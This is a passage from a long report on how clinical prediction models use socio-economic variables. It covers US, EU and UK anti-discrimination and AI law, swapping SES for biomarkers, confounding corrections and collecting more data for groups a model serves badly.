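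The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that start on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* tied the decision support change to the general effective date, and Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December for it. The disclosure duty remains in force until then.

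After that date, hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts under Section 1557, but with less information. Models that include race, income or ZIP code will be harder to spot. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital, which may serve more poor patients, has less bargaining power.

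The redesign was also a burden for developers, who had to build screens and procedures to disclose social data by the end of 2024 under a requirement that disappears two years later.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses whether software that counts as a medical device is safe and effective for its intended use. No FDA rule forbids SES as an input, but a developer whose model performs badly for poorer patients could still have trouble if the errors cast doubt on the product's effectiveness. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers of AI devices report performance for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex and race.

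The FDA does not review many models. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decision is not a device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance so that it oversees less of this software. OCR has warned that FDA authorisation does not rule out discrimination, because bias can appear after a hospital starts to use a product.

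If a model needs FDA clearance, removing SES from it can require a new submission. Manufacturers must make one when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and removing SES could do so if it moves patients across a treatment threshold. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for specified future changes. A developer that expects the rules on social data to change could include a version without SES in such a plan.

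### State laws

American states differ on whether unequal effects alone can count as unlawful discrimination. California's Government Code section 11135 bars discrimination in programmes that receive state money, and its regulations cover discriminatory effects. A Californian hospital could therefore face a disparate-impact complaint about race even after HHS has stopped pursuing such complaints. Section 11135 does not list SES as a protected characteristic either. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that the state's main civil rights law for businesses allowed a landlord to require a minimum income.

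Another California law, in force since January 2025, limits how health insurers use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. The tool must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. An area deprivation score is data about a group, so an insurer could not refuse care based on that score alone.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

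Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and users of AI in health care and other important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unequal effects. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow time for amendments, so anyone who relies on it needs to check the current text. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he criticised Colorado's by name in the order.

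### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems. A clinical prediction model is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, which includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It is also high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as triaging emergency patients or helping public authorities decide who is eligible for health services.

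Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to examine their training data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, damage their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and must reflect where and in what setting it will be used. A model trained on the records of patients with good access to care would be hard to defend under this article if a hospital used it on all its patients.

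Article 15 of the Act also covers feedback loops, such as the one between low predictions and missing tests. Developers of systems that keep learning after sale must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later versions.

Testing for bias against poorer patients is legally easier than testing for bias by ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as a sensitive category, and Article 10 of the AI Act allows developers to use such data to correct bias only under strict conditions. Income, education and postcode are not sensitive categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

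Article 21 of the EU Charter goes further than American law on SES because it prohibits discrimination based on social origin, property or birth. The Charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The EU's equal treatment directives cover race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not social origin or property. The AI Act may partly fill this gap, because "fundamental rights" in Article 10 naturally includes the rights in the Charter. On that reading, developers have to look for bias by wealth as well as by race. Courts have not yet settled the question.

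European law on race can also protect people in poor districts. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had hung its meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court held that the practice could be discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, and that the complainant, a shopkeeper who was not Roma, could rely on this because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. It left a national court to decide whether the company could justify the practice. A hospital model that lowers the priority of everyone in such a district raises a similar question.

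Some member states explicitly prohibit discrimination on economic grounds. French law added place of residence to its protected grounds in 2014 and vulnerability due to a person's economic situation in 2016, so postcode is itself close to being a protected ground there.

The AI Act set most duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices, so that fewer of its duties would bind device makers directly. A hospital signing a long contract should find out which dates and duties apply at that time, and can ask for the checks in Article 10 regardless. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide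 turnover, whichever is higher.

### The United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, does not list SES among its nine protected characteristics, but it prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people who share a characteristic such as race at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why the rule disadvantages their group. This helps a patient who can show that a model ranks their ethnic group lower but cannot see how it works.

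Public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to bought-in software in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used facial recognition without checking whether it was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer had kept its training data secret. The court ruled that the police had breached the duty and could not pass it on to the supplier. An NHS hospital that buys a prediction model has the same duty.

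Section 1 of the Act contains a separate socio-economic duty, which requires public bodies making strategic decisions to give due regard to reducing inequalities of outcome that result from socio-economic disadvantage. Scotland brought the duty into force in April 2018 and Wales in March 2021, and in both countries it covers health boards. No government has brought it into force in England since the Act passed in 2010, although the one elected in 2024 promised to.

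The duty is weaker than a ban on discrimination. It concerns how a body makes major decisions and does not guarantee any result. Individuals cannot claim compensation for a breach, but they can ask a court to review the decision. English health bodies have a narrower duty under the National Health Service Act 2006, which requires the boards that plan local care to have regard to the need to reduce inequalities in access and outcomes.

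British practice treats deprivation mainly as a reason to give more care. QRISK, for example, makes more people in deprived areas eligible for statins. The socio-economic duty supports using postcode in this way, and would require a health board to explain its use of a tool that had the opposite effect.

### A hospital tool that uses postcode

Suppose a company sells a tool that predicts length of stay from age, clinical data and postcode. Hospitals assign case managers to the patients with the shortest predicted stays, as the University of Chicago's hospital had planned to do. One hospital has 1,000 patients from richer districts, 7% of them Black, and 1,000 from poorer districts, 61% of them Black. If 30% of the patients from richer districts and 15% of those from poorer districts get a case manager, about 17% of Black patients and 26% of other patients get one.

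**United States.** The hospital has to list the tool under 92.210 because it uses age, and then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. It would not have had to list the tool for using postcode alone. The gap between 17% and 26% is no longer enough for HHS to act under Title VI, so an investigator would look for signs that someone chose postcode because of race. In California, the same gap could support a complaint under state law. A tool that plans discharges is unlikely to count as a medical device, so the FDA probably does not regulate it. From 28 December 2026, a hospital may have to ask the company to find out whether the tool uses postcode.

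A poor white patient in the same hospital has a 15% chance of getting a case manager, half that of a patient from a richer district, but has no claim under federal anti-discrimination law. The Black patients can at least argue that postcode is a proxy for race.

**European Union.** If most residents of the poorer district belong to an ethnic minority, EU racial equality law requires the hospital to justify using postcode. That would be difficult if a model using only clinical data predicted almost as well. In most member states, poor patients from the ethnic majority would have to rely on the Charter, with uncertain prospects, though in France they could complain about the use of residence itself. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply only if allocating case managers counts as a decision about eligibility for health services, which is debatable. If it does, a public hospital must also assess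 the effect on fundamental rights before using the tool.

**United Kingdom.** An ethnic minority patient in Leeds could claim indirect discrimination, and the hospital would have to show that its rule was proportionate. Freeing beds sooner is a legitimate aim, but helping the patients with the fewest obstacles to discharge may be a poor way to achieve it. In a Glasgow district where nearly all the poorer patients are white, a race claim would probably fail, and the socio-economic duty matters more. If the health board adopted the tool across all its hospitals, the decision would probably count as strategic, so a court could ask whether the board had considered the effect on poorer patients. The duty also applies in Wales, but it is not in force in England.

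If the company deleted postcode, the tool might still infer much of the same information from past visits. The hospital could instead keep postcode but give case managers to the patients with the longest expected stays, which would fit the socio-economic duty in Scotland and Wales. No US federal law protects patients for being richer, but the hospital should be able to show that it changed the rule to shorten long stays and not to alter the racial mix of the patients it helps.

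## Replacing socio-economic variables with biomedical ones

A hospital can avoid much of the legal risk of socio-economic variables by replacing them with biomedical ones. This works if the new measurement captures the risk that socio-economic status (SES) stood in for, which it can't do if poorer patients never get the measurement or if their risk comes from something no test can detect, such as a job that makes them miss appointments.

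### Three questions for each variable

A developer can ask three questions about each possible input:

- Can staff measure it now, and in the same way for every patient?
- Does its value, or its link to the recorded outcome, depend on the care that patients could get before?
- Does it bear on the effect of the treatment, so that patients with different values gain different amounts?

The last question does not automatically rule out SES. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks prevents more of them in people at higher risk, so anything that truly raises risk affects how much the drug helps. Poverty sometimes raises risk.

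| Input | Measured now, the same way for everyone? | Depends on earlier care? | Bears on the effect of treatment? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | No | Often | Keep |
| Systolic blood pressure | Yes, if staff take it at the visit | A little, because drugs lower it | Yes, for blood-pressure drugs | Keep |
| HbA1c | Yes, if everyone has the test | A little, because treatment lowers it | Yes, for diabetes drugs | Keep, and test patients who have no result |
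| Cystatin C (a blood test of kidney function) | Yes, if the laboratory offers it | No | Yes, for drugs that the kidneys clear | Keep |
| Genetic score | Yes, but its accuracy varies with ancestry | No | Sometimes | Keep only if it works in every group |
| Severity of pain | Not if clinicians judge it | No | Sometimes | Use the patient's own rating |
| Family history | No, because some patients know less than others | Yes, on relatives' care | Sometimes | Record "don't know" separately from "no" |
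| Diagnosis on file | No | Yes | Often | Replace with a test for the disease |
| Emergency visits last year | No | Yes | Seldom | Drop, unless poorer patients then lose care they need |
| Area deprivation score | Yes, but it describes the area | Its link to recorded illness does | Sometimes | Use it to estimate effects, and in the advice only where it corrects an underestimate |

Some of the doubtful inputs are rare in short checklists. Obra and colleagues found abdominal pain in 1.9% of their 690 instruments and family history in 1.4%, compared with 32.6% for age. Models that use whole medical records are more likely to include past diagnoses and visits.

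*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for models that recommend a treatment. Developers fix the time of the treatment decision and discard any variable that the treatment could have affected. For each remaining variable, they ask clinicians whether it plausibly influenced past treatment decisions and whether it plausibly influences the outcome. They keep every variable that influences the outcome and discard the rest. A variable that influenced only the treatment, such as which doctor was on duty, can make the estimates less precise.

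Gutman and colleagues applied the procedure to 2,157 hospital stays by heart failure patients whose kidneys had begun to fail. Their model used about 200 variables, including earlier admissions and the timing of laboratory tests, both of which are path-dependent. They advise against dismissing administrative data outright, because highly predictive models may rely on it. Using such data is easier to defend in a model of hospital patients, who are all already receiving care, than in one that also covers people who seldom see a doctor.

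SES often influences both who gets treated and how patients fare, so developers following Gutman and colleagues' procedure would usually keep it. Applying the three questions would often mean leaving it out of the advice. Developers can follow both approaches by using SES to estimate a treatment's effect, then averaging the estimate over SES before using the model to give advice.

### Averaging out socio-economic status

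Suppose 1,000 richer and 1,000 poorer patients have identical biomarkers. The hospital's old records show who received a certain treatment and who recovered.

| | Richer | Poorer | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover without treatment | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Recover with treatment | 70% | 44% | 57% |
| Benefit of treatment | 10 points | 4 points | 7 points |
| Share treated in the past | 80% | 20% | 50% |

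A developer who deleted SES from these records would find that 648 of the 1,000 treated patients recovered, compared with 440 of the 1,000 untreated ones. The treatment would seem to raise the recovery rate by 20.8 percentage points, three times its true average benefit. This estimate is confounded by SES because most of the treated patients were richer, and richer patients recover more often with or without treatment.

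To remove the confounding, the developer estimates the benefit within each SES group, then averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the patients who have the same biomarkers. If *x* stands for the biomarkers, *s* for the SES group, *T* for treatment (1 if given, 0 if not) and *Y* for the outcome, then:

benefit(*x*) = sum over *s* of P(*s* | *x*) × [E(*Y* | *T* = 1, *x*, *s*) − E(*Y* | *T* = 0, *x*, *s*)]

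Here that is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points. The doctor enters only the biomarkers and sees the same 7 points for every patient.

*Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) develops this approach for predicting outcomes under a given treatment. Runtime confounding occurs when a variable that influenced both past decisions and outcomes is in the training data but the finished model cannot use it. The first step is to train a model on all the variables, using only patients who received the treatment. The second is to train another model to reproduce the first one's predictions from the permitted variables alone. Filling in the missing variable with a guess based on the permitted ones would not remove the bias.

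Coston and colleagues prefer a version that also estimates each patient's chance of receiving the treatment and uses it to correct the first model's errors. The additional error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so a good model of who got treated can make up for a poor model of who recovered. Like other estimates from ordinary records, both versions assume that the records include every source of confounding. They also assume that every kind of patient had some chance of the treatment. If no poorer patient had ever received it, the records could not show how much it helps them.

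A randomised trial avoids the confounding, but its average still depends on who took part. If nine in ten participants were richer, the trial would show an average benefit of 9.4 points, while the expected benefit in a clinic where nine in ten patients are poorer would be 4.6. Anyone averaging the effects therefore needs to know the mix of patients where doctors will use the model. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) discusses trials of this kind, which record sensitive characteristics that a policymaker may not use when deciding who gets treatment.

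### Who gains and who loses

Suppose the treatment's side effects do as much harm as a 5-point fall in the chance of recovery, so doctors offer it when the expected benefit is at least 5 points. The table shows each patient's net gain, in points, under different rules.

| Rule | Richer patient | Poorer patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use SES in the advice: treat richer patients only | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |
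| Average SES out: treat everyone | +5 | −1 | +2 |
| Treat everyone, and help poorer patients complete treatment | +5 | +2 | +3.5, before the cost of the help |

Averaging SES out leaves each poorer patient 1 point worse off, because they get a treatment that does them slightly more harm than good. But if the 5 points represent the price of the treatment to the hospital, poorer patients gain 4 points each from averaging and lose them if the model uses SES. If the threshold were 8, the averaged benefit of 7 would be below it, and richer patients would miss a treatment worth 10 points to them.

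Tan, Seymour and colleagues (2022), in *RISE*, propose choosing the treatment that gives the best result for whichever group does worst. In their example, one treatment scores 30 for one group and 0 for the other, while the alternative scores 11 and 13. The first treatment has the higher average, 15 to 12, but they would choose the alternative because its lowest score is 11 rather than 0. Over the whole example, their rule lowers the average score from 15.5 to 13 but raises the score of the most vulnerable patients from 2.5 to 14.

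This rule would work badly in the invented case. Once side effects are counted, the poorer group scores 39 with treatment and 40 without it, so the hospital would treat nobody. Each poorer patient would avoid a loss of 1 point, but each richer patient would miss a gain of 5 points. Tan and colleagues' two medical applications concerned laboratory results that arrive too late to inform a decision, so they do not show how the rule performs with SES.

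A hospital can also measure what it loses by leaving out SES. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) mentions socio-economic variables in clinical tools as an example of inputs that developers may have in training but not be allowed to use later. Its test uses half of the records to produce two treatment rules, one with the restricted variable and one without, and the other half to estimate how much better patients would do under the rule that includes it. The developer can then subtract the cost of collecting the variable. The paper also covers series of decisions, in which an early mistake affects later ones. Its evidence consists of proofs and simulations.

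In the invented case, the test would show a loss of 0.5 points per patient, the difference between 2.5 and 2. A hospital that looked only at this figure would add SES to the advice and stop treating poorer patients.

The hospital should first ask why poorer patients benefit less. Suppose the treatment adds 10 points for anyone who completes it and nothing for anyone else. All the richer patients complete it, but only 40% of the poorer ones do, because the others cannot pay for the later doses or take time off work. Advice based on SES would then deny the treatment to the 40% who would have gained as much as any richer patient. If free drugs and transport raised completion to 70%, the poorer group's average benefit would rise from 4 points to 7, above the 5-point threshold. The hospital would need to test whether its help works that well, but completion would only need to reach 50% for the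 treatment to be worthwhile. Patients' answers about whether they can get to appointments would also predict completion better than their postcodes do.

### Kidney function without a race term

The best-known case of a biomarker replacing a social variable involves race. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR directly requires tracking how fast the body clears a tracer, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The standard 2009 equation also used age, sex and race.

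In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the race term. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months comparing the options on six criteria, including the availability of each test and the consequences for patients. It recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new version of the creatinine equation, fitted without race.

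Dropping race from a creatinine equation can make its estimates of kidney function less accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies of the change. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, found that it put patients in the right stage of kidney disease about as often as before, but its estimates were still modestly biased. Hsu and colleagues found larger bias and lower accuracy, even after they accounted for other influences on creatinine.

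The accuracy of equations for estimating kidney function from cystatin C, a protein that most cells release at a steady rate, did not depend on race. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that the 2021 race-free equations combining creatinine and cystatin C were more accurate and left smaller differences between Black and other participants.

The new equations do not work equally well for everyone. Peng, Ang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards equations for estimating glomerular filtration rate without demographic characteristics* that the developers used data mainly from white and Black participants. Such studies usually did not include patients with cancer. Smoking, obesity and inflammation can also raise cystatin C without any change in the kidneys. All three are more common among poorer people, so the test could overstate their kidney disease.

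Cystatin C could replace race because race was a proxy for something about the body that creatinine measured badly. SES is sometimes a proxy too, for example for undiagnosed diabetes, and an HbA1c test can then replace it. But SES also predicts things that a blood test cannot measure because they have not happened yet, such as years of poor housing or prescriptions that a patient will not be able to afford.

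### Social, biological and genetic data compared

*Evaluating the performance of personal, social, health-related, biomarker and genetic data* (Green, 2021) compared how well different kinds of data predict whether 6,830 British adults in a household survey later reported a long-standing illness or disability. Personal data included age and sex, social data included occupation and education, health-related data included body weight and grip strength, and biomarkers included cholesterol and hormones. The table gives the AUCs for the neural network, which were the highest of any method compared.

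| Data | Illness one year later | Illness five years later | Illness one year later, people without one at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Social | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Health-related | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Biomarkers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Genetic | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| All together | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Biomarkers ranked people by risk about as well as social data did, so replacing social data with biomarkers would hardly change the AUC, but it would change which people the model identifies. For illness one year later, the model with social data identified 47% of the people who reported an illness. The model with biomarkers identified 43%, but it was better at correctly classifying healthy people. Green did not report results separately for richer and poorer people, so the comparison does not show whose illnesses each model missed.

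About 40% of the sample had a long-standing illness at the start, and health-related data did well partly because they reflected it. Among people who began without one, no kind of data predicted much better than age. Genetic data predicted no better than guessing, but fewer than 7,000 people is too small a sample to estimate the effects of many genetic variants, each of which is usually small. Scores from much larger studies might do better. The sample was also older and less educated than the whole survey, with 27% having no qualifications compared with 16%.

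### Lost accuracy and missing tests

As the Scottish heart scores showed, leaving SES out can make a model less accurate. Some people accept this loss of accuracy on principle. Manski describes the movement to remove race from risk models as partly non-utilitarian, meaning that its supporters object to some disparities for reasons other than their effect on average health. A hospital could take the same view of income, but it should first estimate the loss and find out which patients bear it. If poorer patients bear most of it, leaving income out would harm the people it is meant to protect.

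Missing tests can also distort what a model learns from biomarkers. In *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026), correcting for how neighbourhood disadvantage affects visits and test orders about doubled the estimated effect of disadvantage on HbA1c. A model trained on the uncorrected results would therefore underestimate the link between disadvantage and high blood sugar.

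Developers often replace a missing test result with the median of other patients' results and add a variable that marks the result as missing. Gutman and colleagues did this in their heart failure model. Because whether a result is missing partly reflects SES, the marker brings a path-dependent variable back into the model. Testing everyone would avoid this but requires money and staff time.

Even a test that everyone gets may not work equally well for everyone. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through a finger clip, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) cites studies of this in COVID-19 patients and in American veterans' hospitals. A model that replaced race or SES with an oximeter reading could make some Black patients look healthier than they are. Most genetic scores also predict less well in people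 without European ancestry, because researchers built them on data from people of European ancestry.

### Insurance type in a chest X-ray

A model can sometimes infer SES from biomedical data alone. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) describes a neural network that predicted from an X-ray whether a patient had Medicaid, with an AUC of 0.70. But age alone gave the same AUC, and the network could estimate age from an X-ray very well. AuntMinnie's *AI finds there's more on chest x-rays than meets the eye* reports that a Mount Sinai team predicted insurance status with an AUC of 0.709.

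Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained three models to distinguish public from private insurance using chest X-rays. To try to rule out age and illness as explanations, they used only patients under 65 whose X-rays showed no disease and no medical devices, which left 36,255 images from a Boston hospital and 6,261 from Stanford. The best model had an AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford. When they assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

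Models given only age, sex and race reached an AUC of at most 0.59. Training on white patients alone barely changed the Boston result (0.695) and lowered the Stanford result to 0.65, perhaps because few images remained. The information was spread across the X-ray. When Chen and colleagues divided each image into nine squares, a model trained on any single square still had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.64.

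Chen and colleagues think the signal probably comes from the body, which nutrition, stress and other illnesses shape over time, but they cannot rule out differences in how staff took the images. Their controls also leave simpler explanations possible. They grouped age into only three bands, so the models could have used finer differences in age. Their "public insurance" group combined Medicaid with Medicare, which at that age mostly covers disabled or seriously ill people. The models could also have used body weight, since the 2020 study found that a network could recognise obesity from an X-ray with an AUC of 0.91.

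An AUC of 0.70 is too low to identify an individual's insurance reliably, but it could shift a model's average predictions for a group. Chen and colleagues did not test whether that happens when a model diagnoses disease, but the 2020 study tested an extreme case. It used training images selected so that a patient characteristic, such as sex or insurance, matched the diagnosis perfectly, then tested the models on images without that link. For insurance and most of the other characteristics, these models performed substantially worse than models trained on balanced data. Hospital records would not contain such a perfect match, so the effect in practice would be smaller.

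Audits of X-ray models have found differences between insurance groups. *CheXclusion* (2020) found that patients with Medicaid fared worst. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) suggests that age explains part of such gaps. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of X-rays in the Medicare group, 28% in the Medicaid group and 32% in the private insurance group. Within hospitals, the false positive rate differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of 117 models. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, it differed significantly in 18.

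That drop exaggerates the role of age, because smaller comparison groups make real differences harder to detect. The typical gap in false positive rates fell only from 8.9 to 6.3 points, while the gap that chance alone would produce rose from 2.0 to 5.4 points.

Chen and colleagues want methods that remove the influence of features that reveal only SES and reduce the influence of those that reflect both SES and disease. The second aim could harm poorer patients. If poverty has weakened someone's bones or lungs, an X-ray model that detects the damage is measuring a real risk, and suppressing the feature would hide that risk. But if the model learns that patients with public insurance have fewer recorded diagnoses, it will repeat the gaps in their care. The AUC for insurance type doesn't show which is happening, so a developer has to compare the model's predictions with an outcome that does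 not depend on access to care, separately for richer and poorer patients.

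## Collecting more data for the groups a model serves badly

When a model's predictions are less accurate for poorer patients, a developer can keep the same variables and collect more data (subgroup-aware acquisition). The developer can improve the model for later patients by adding people from the badly served group to the training data, for example by recruiting at clinics for uninsured people. A doctor can improve one patient's prediction straight away by ordering an extra test when the prediction is uncertain, such as an HbA1c test for someone whose predicted risk of diabetes is near the treatment threshold. The right choice depends on why the model makes errors.

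### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error in each group into three parts, each of which needs a different remedy.

| Part of the error | Where it comes from | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Patients with identical inputs have different outcomes, so even the best possible model makes mistakes | Measure another variable |
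| Bias | The model is too simple to fit the pattern in the group | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | The group has so few records that a different sample would have produced different predictions | Add patients |

Bias here has a narrower meaning than unfairness. A model has high bias for a group if, for example, it gives family history the same weight for everyone even though that group's reports of it are less reliable. Letting the weight differ between groups, as researchers did for bowel cancer, can reduce this bias without new data.

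The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs, then without new information a model can give both groups the same error only by adding bias or variance for one of them. Many methods that force error rates to be equal do this, so they make predictions worse for some people. Chen and colleagues consider this hard to justify where a wrong prediction can be fatal, and they recommend collecting data first.

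Chen and colleagues tested the idea on the notes of 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital, using a model that predicted death in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Error fell in every ethnic group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed. Among cancer patients, error rates still ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. They suggest looking for patient groups with gaps like this one and collecting more variables or more patients for them.

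### An invented learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the number of records grows. Suppose that the share of wrong predictions in a group with *n* records is:

error = 0.10 + 2/√*n*

The second term is variance, which shrinks as records are added. The 0.10 is a floor made up of noise and any remaining bias. Suppose doctors have not given one group a blood test that the model needs, and this raises that group's floor to 0.16.

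| Records from the group | Error with the blood test | Error without the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| 1,600 | 0.150 | 0.210 |
| 10,000 | 0.120 | 0.180 |
| 11,200 | 0.119 | 0.179 |
| No limit | 0.100 | 0.160 |

Adding 1,200 records to a group that has 400 cuts the model's error for that group from 0.20 to 0.15, while adding them to a group that has 10,000 cuts the error only from 0.120 to about 0.119. If poorer patients are the small group, a hospital gains far more by recruiting them than by recruiting more of the patients it already sees.

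A group without the blood test can close the gap with a group that has it only by getting the test. A group with 10,000 records and no test has an error of 0.180. Another 1,200 records would lower that error by 0.001, while the test would lower it by 0.06. Without the test, no number of records would bring the error below 0.16.

Chen and colleagues estimate real curves by training a model on samples of increasing size and fitting a formula of this shape, with the exponent free to vary. They warn that the floor is hard to estimate from small samples, where variance makes up most of the error. A developer with 400 records from poorer patients may therefore be unable to tell whether the floor is 0.10 or 0.16. Comparing two models on the same inputs helps a little. The noise is the same for both, so if the more flexible model has a lower floor, the simpler one was biased.

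The curve also does not measure label bias, which Chen and colleagues leave out of their analysis. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct it.

### When a larger share of the data does not help

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that neither a group's scarcity in the data nor a model's poor performance on it predicts whether the group will benefit from a larger share of the data, though developers often assume they do. They took partly trained models and continued training them on sets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when this extra training included none of them as when it included only them. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had seen none from that source.

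Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by how the model represents the groups internally. If its representations of X-rays from older and younger patients with the same disease are similar, training on one group also works for the other; otherwise, the group the model serves badly needs its own examples. A developer can measure how far apart the representations are before paying for new data.

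Records of people who seldom see a doctor look different because so much is missing from them. By this reasoning, poorer patients' share of the data should matter. But this is an extrapolation, because the experiments used images and text, grouped by features such as sex, ethnicity and image type.

### Whom to recruit next

The simplest rule is to find the group with the highest error, add a patient from it, update the model and repeat. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) prove that for simple models such as logistic regression, this rule brings the worst-off group's error close to its lowest possible value. The method in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) also takes a larger share of its samples from the groups that are harder to classify.

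The rule fails when a group is hard to predict for a reason that more patients won't fix. In the invented case, the group without the blood test can never get below 0.16, while the other group is already at 0.12, so anyone following the rule would spend the whole budget on recruiting and never order a test. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that one hard group can take up all the effort, and suggest mixing in some data from the whole population.

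Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, ask instead where the next dollar will do the most good. Their method goes as follows:

1. Set the budget, the cost of one record from each group, and a weight for how much an improvement in each group counts.
2. Recruit a small starting sample from every group, train the model and measure its performance in each group on other patients.
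3. Estimate how much each group's performance has improved per record over the last few batches.
4. Multiply that by the group's weight and divide by the cost of a record.
5. Buy the next batch from the group with the highest result, retrain, and return to step 3 until the money runs out.

Suppose a record costs $30 in a poorer group that has 400 records and $10 in a richer group that has 10,000, and that the developer trains a separate model for each group. Spending $3,000 would lower the error by 0.011 in the poorer group but by only 0.0003 in the richer one. If the developer gave the two groups' errors equal weight and had enough money, they would recruit only poorer patients until that group had about 4,800 records, then divide the money between the groups.

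A developer can also pay to test patients already in the dataset. If the 400 patients in the poorer group have no blood test results and the test costs $10, testing them all costs $4,000 and lowers the error from 0.26 to 0.20. Spending the same amount on new untested patients would lower it only to about 0.247. The hospital would also have to pay to test future patients, or the model would be missing an input when doctors use it.

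Cai and colleagues prove that their method finds the best division of the budget if each extra record helps less than the last and records from one group do not affect how fast another improves. They also simulated genetic risk scores for people of European and African ancestry, with a budget of 5,000 records. The method came close to the best possible result for a wide range of weights. Always recruiting from the worse-off group did badly because, in the simulation, that was always the European group, whose score barely improved with more data. The African group missed out on a large improvement as a result. Cai and colleagues chose settings that produced this pattern, but real genetic scores usually work worse for people of African ancestry. The simulation shows that always recruiting from the worse-off group can use the budget poorly, but not how often it does.

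Taking cost into account can disadvantage poorer patients, who may be more expensive to reach. In another invented example, about satellite images of four countries, the best plan with equal weights bought no images from the country where they cost twice as much. Compared with buying the same number of images from every country, this plan raised average performance across the four from 18.8 to 21.4 but lowered performance in that country from 19.5 to 17.3. A hospital using the method with equal weights could likewise stop recruiting from a shelter because each visit costs more than a visit to a suburban clinic. The weights in step 1 are meant to prevent this, but someone has to choose them.

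Finding members of the group is also a practical problem. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026), which studies how to divide a budget among sources that reach different mixes of people, notes that planners can often select participants by age in advance but must pay to learn other traits, such as health conditions. Income is similar, since recruiters usually have to ask about it.

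### Whom to test next

Ordering a test for one patient raises a similar problem of value and cost. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, analyses a rule that gives each available test a score:

score = expected fall in uncertainty about the diagnosis − *λ* × cost

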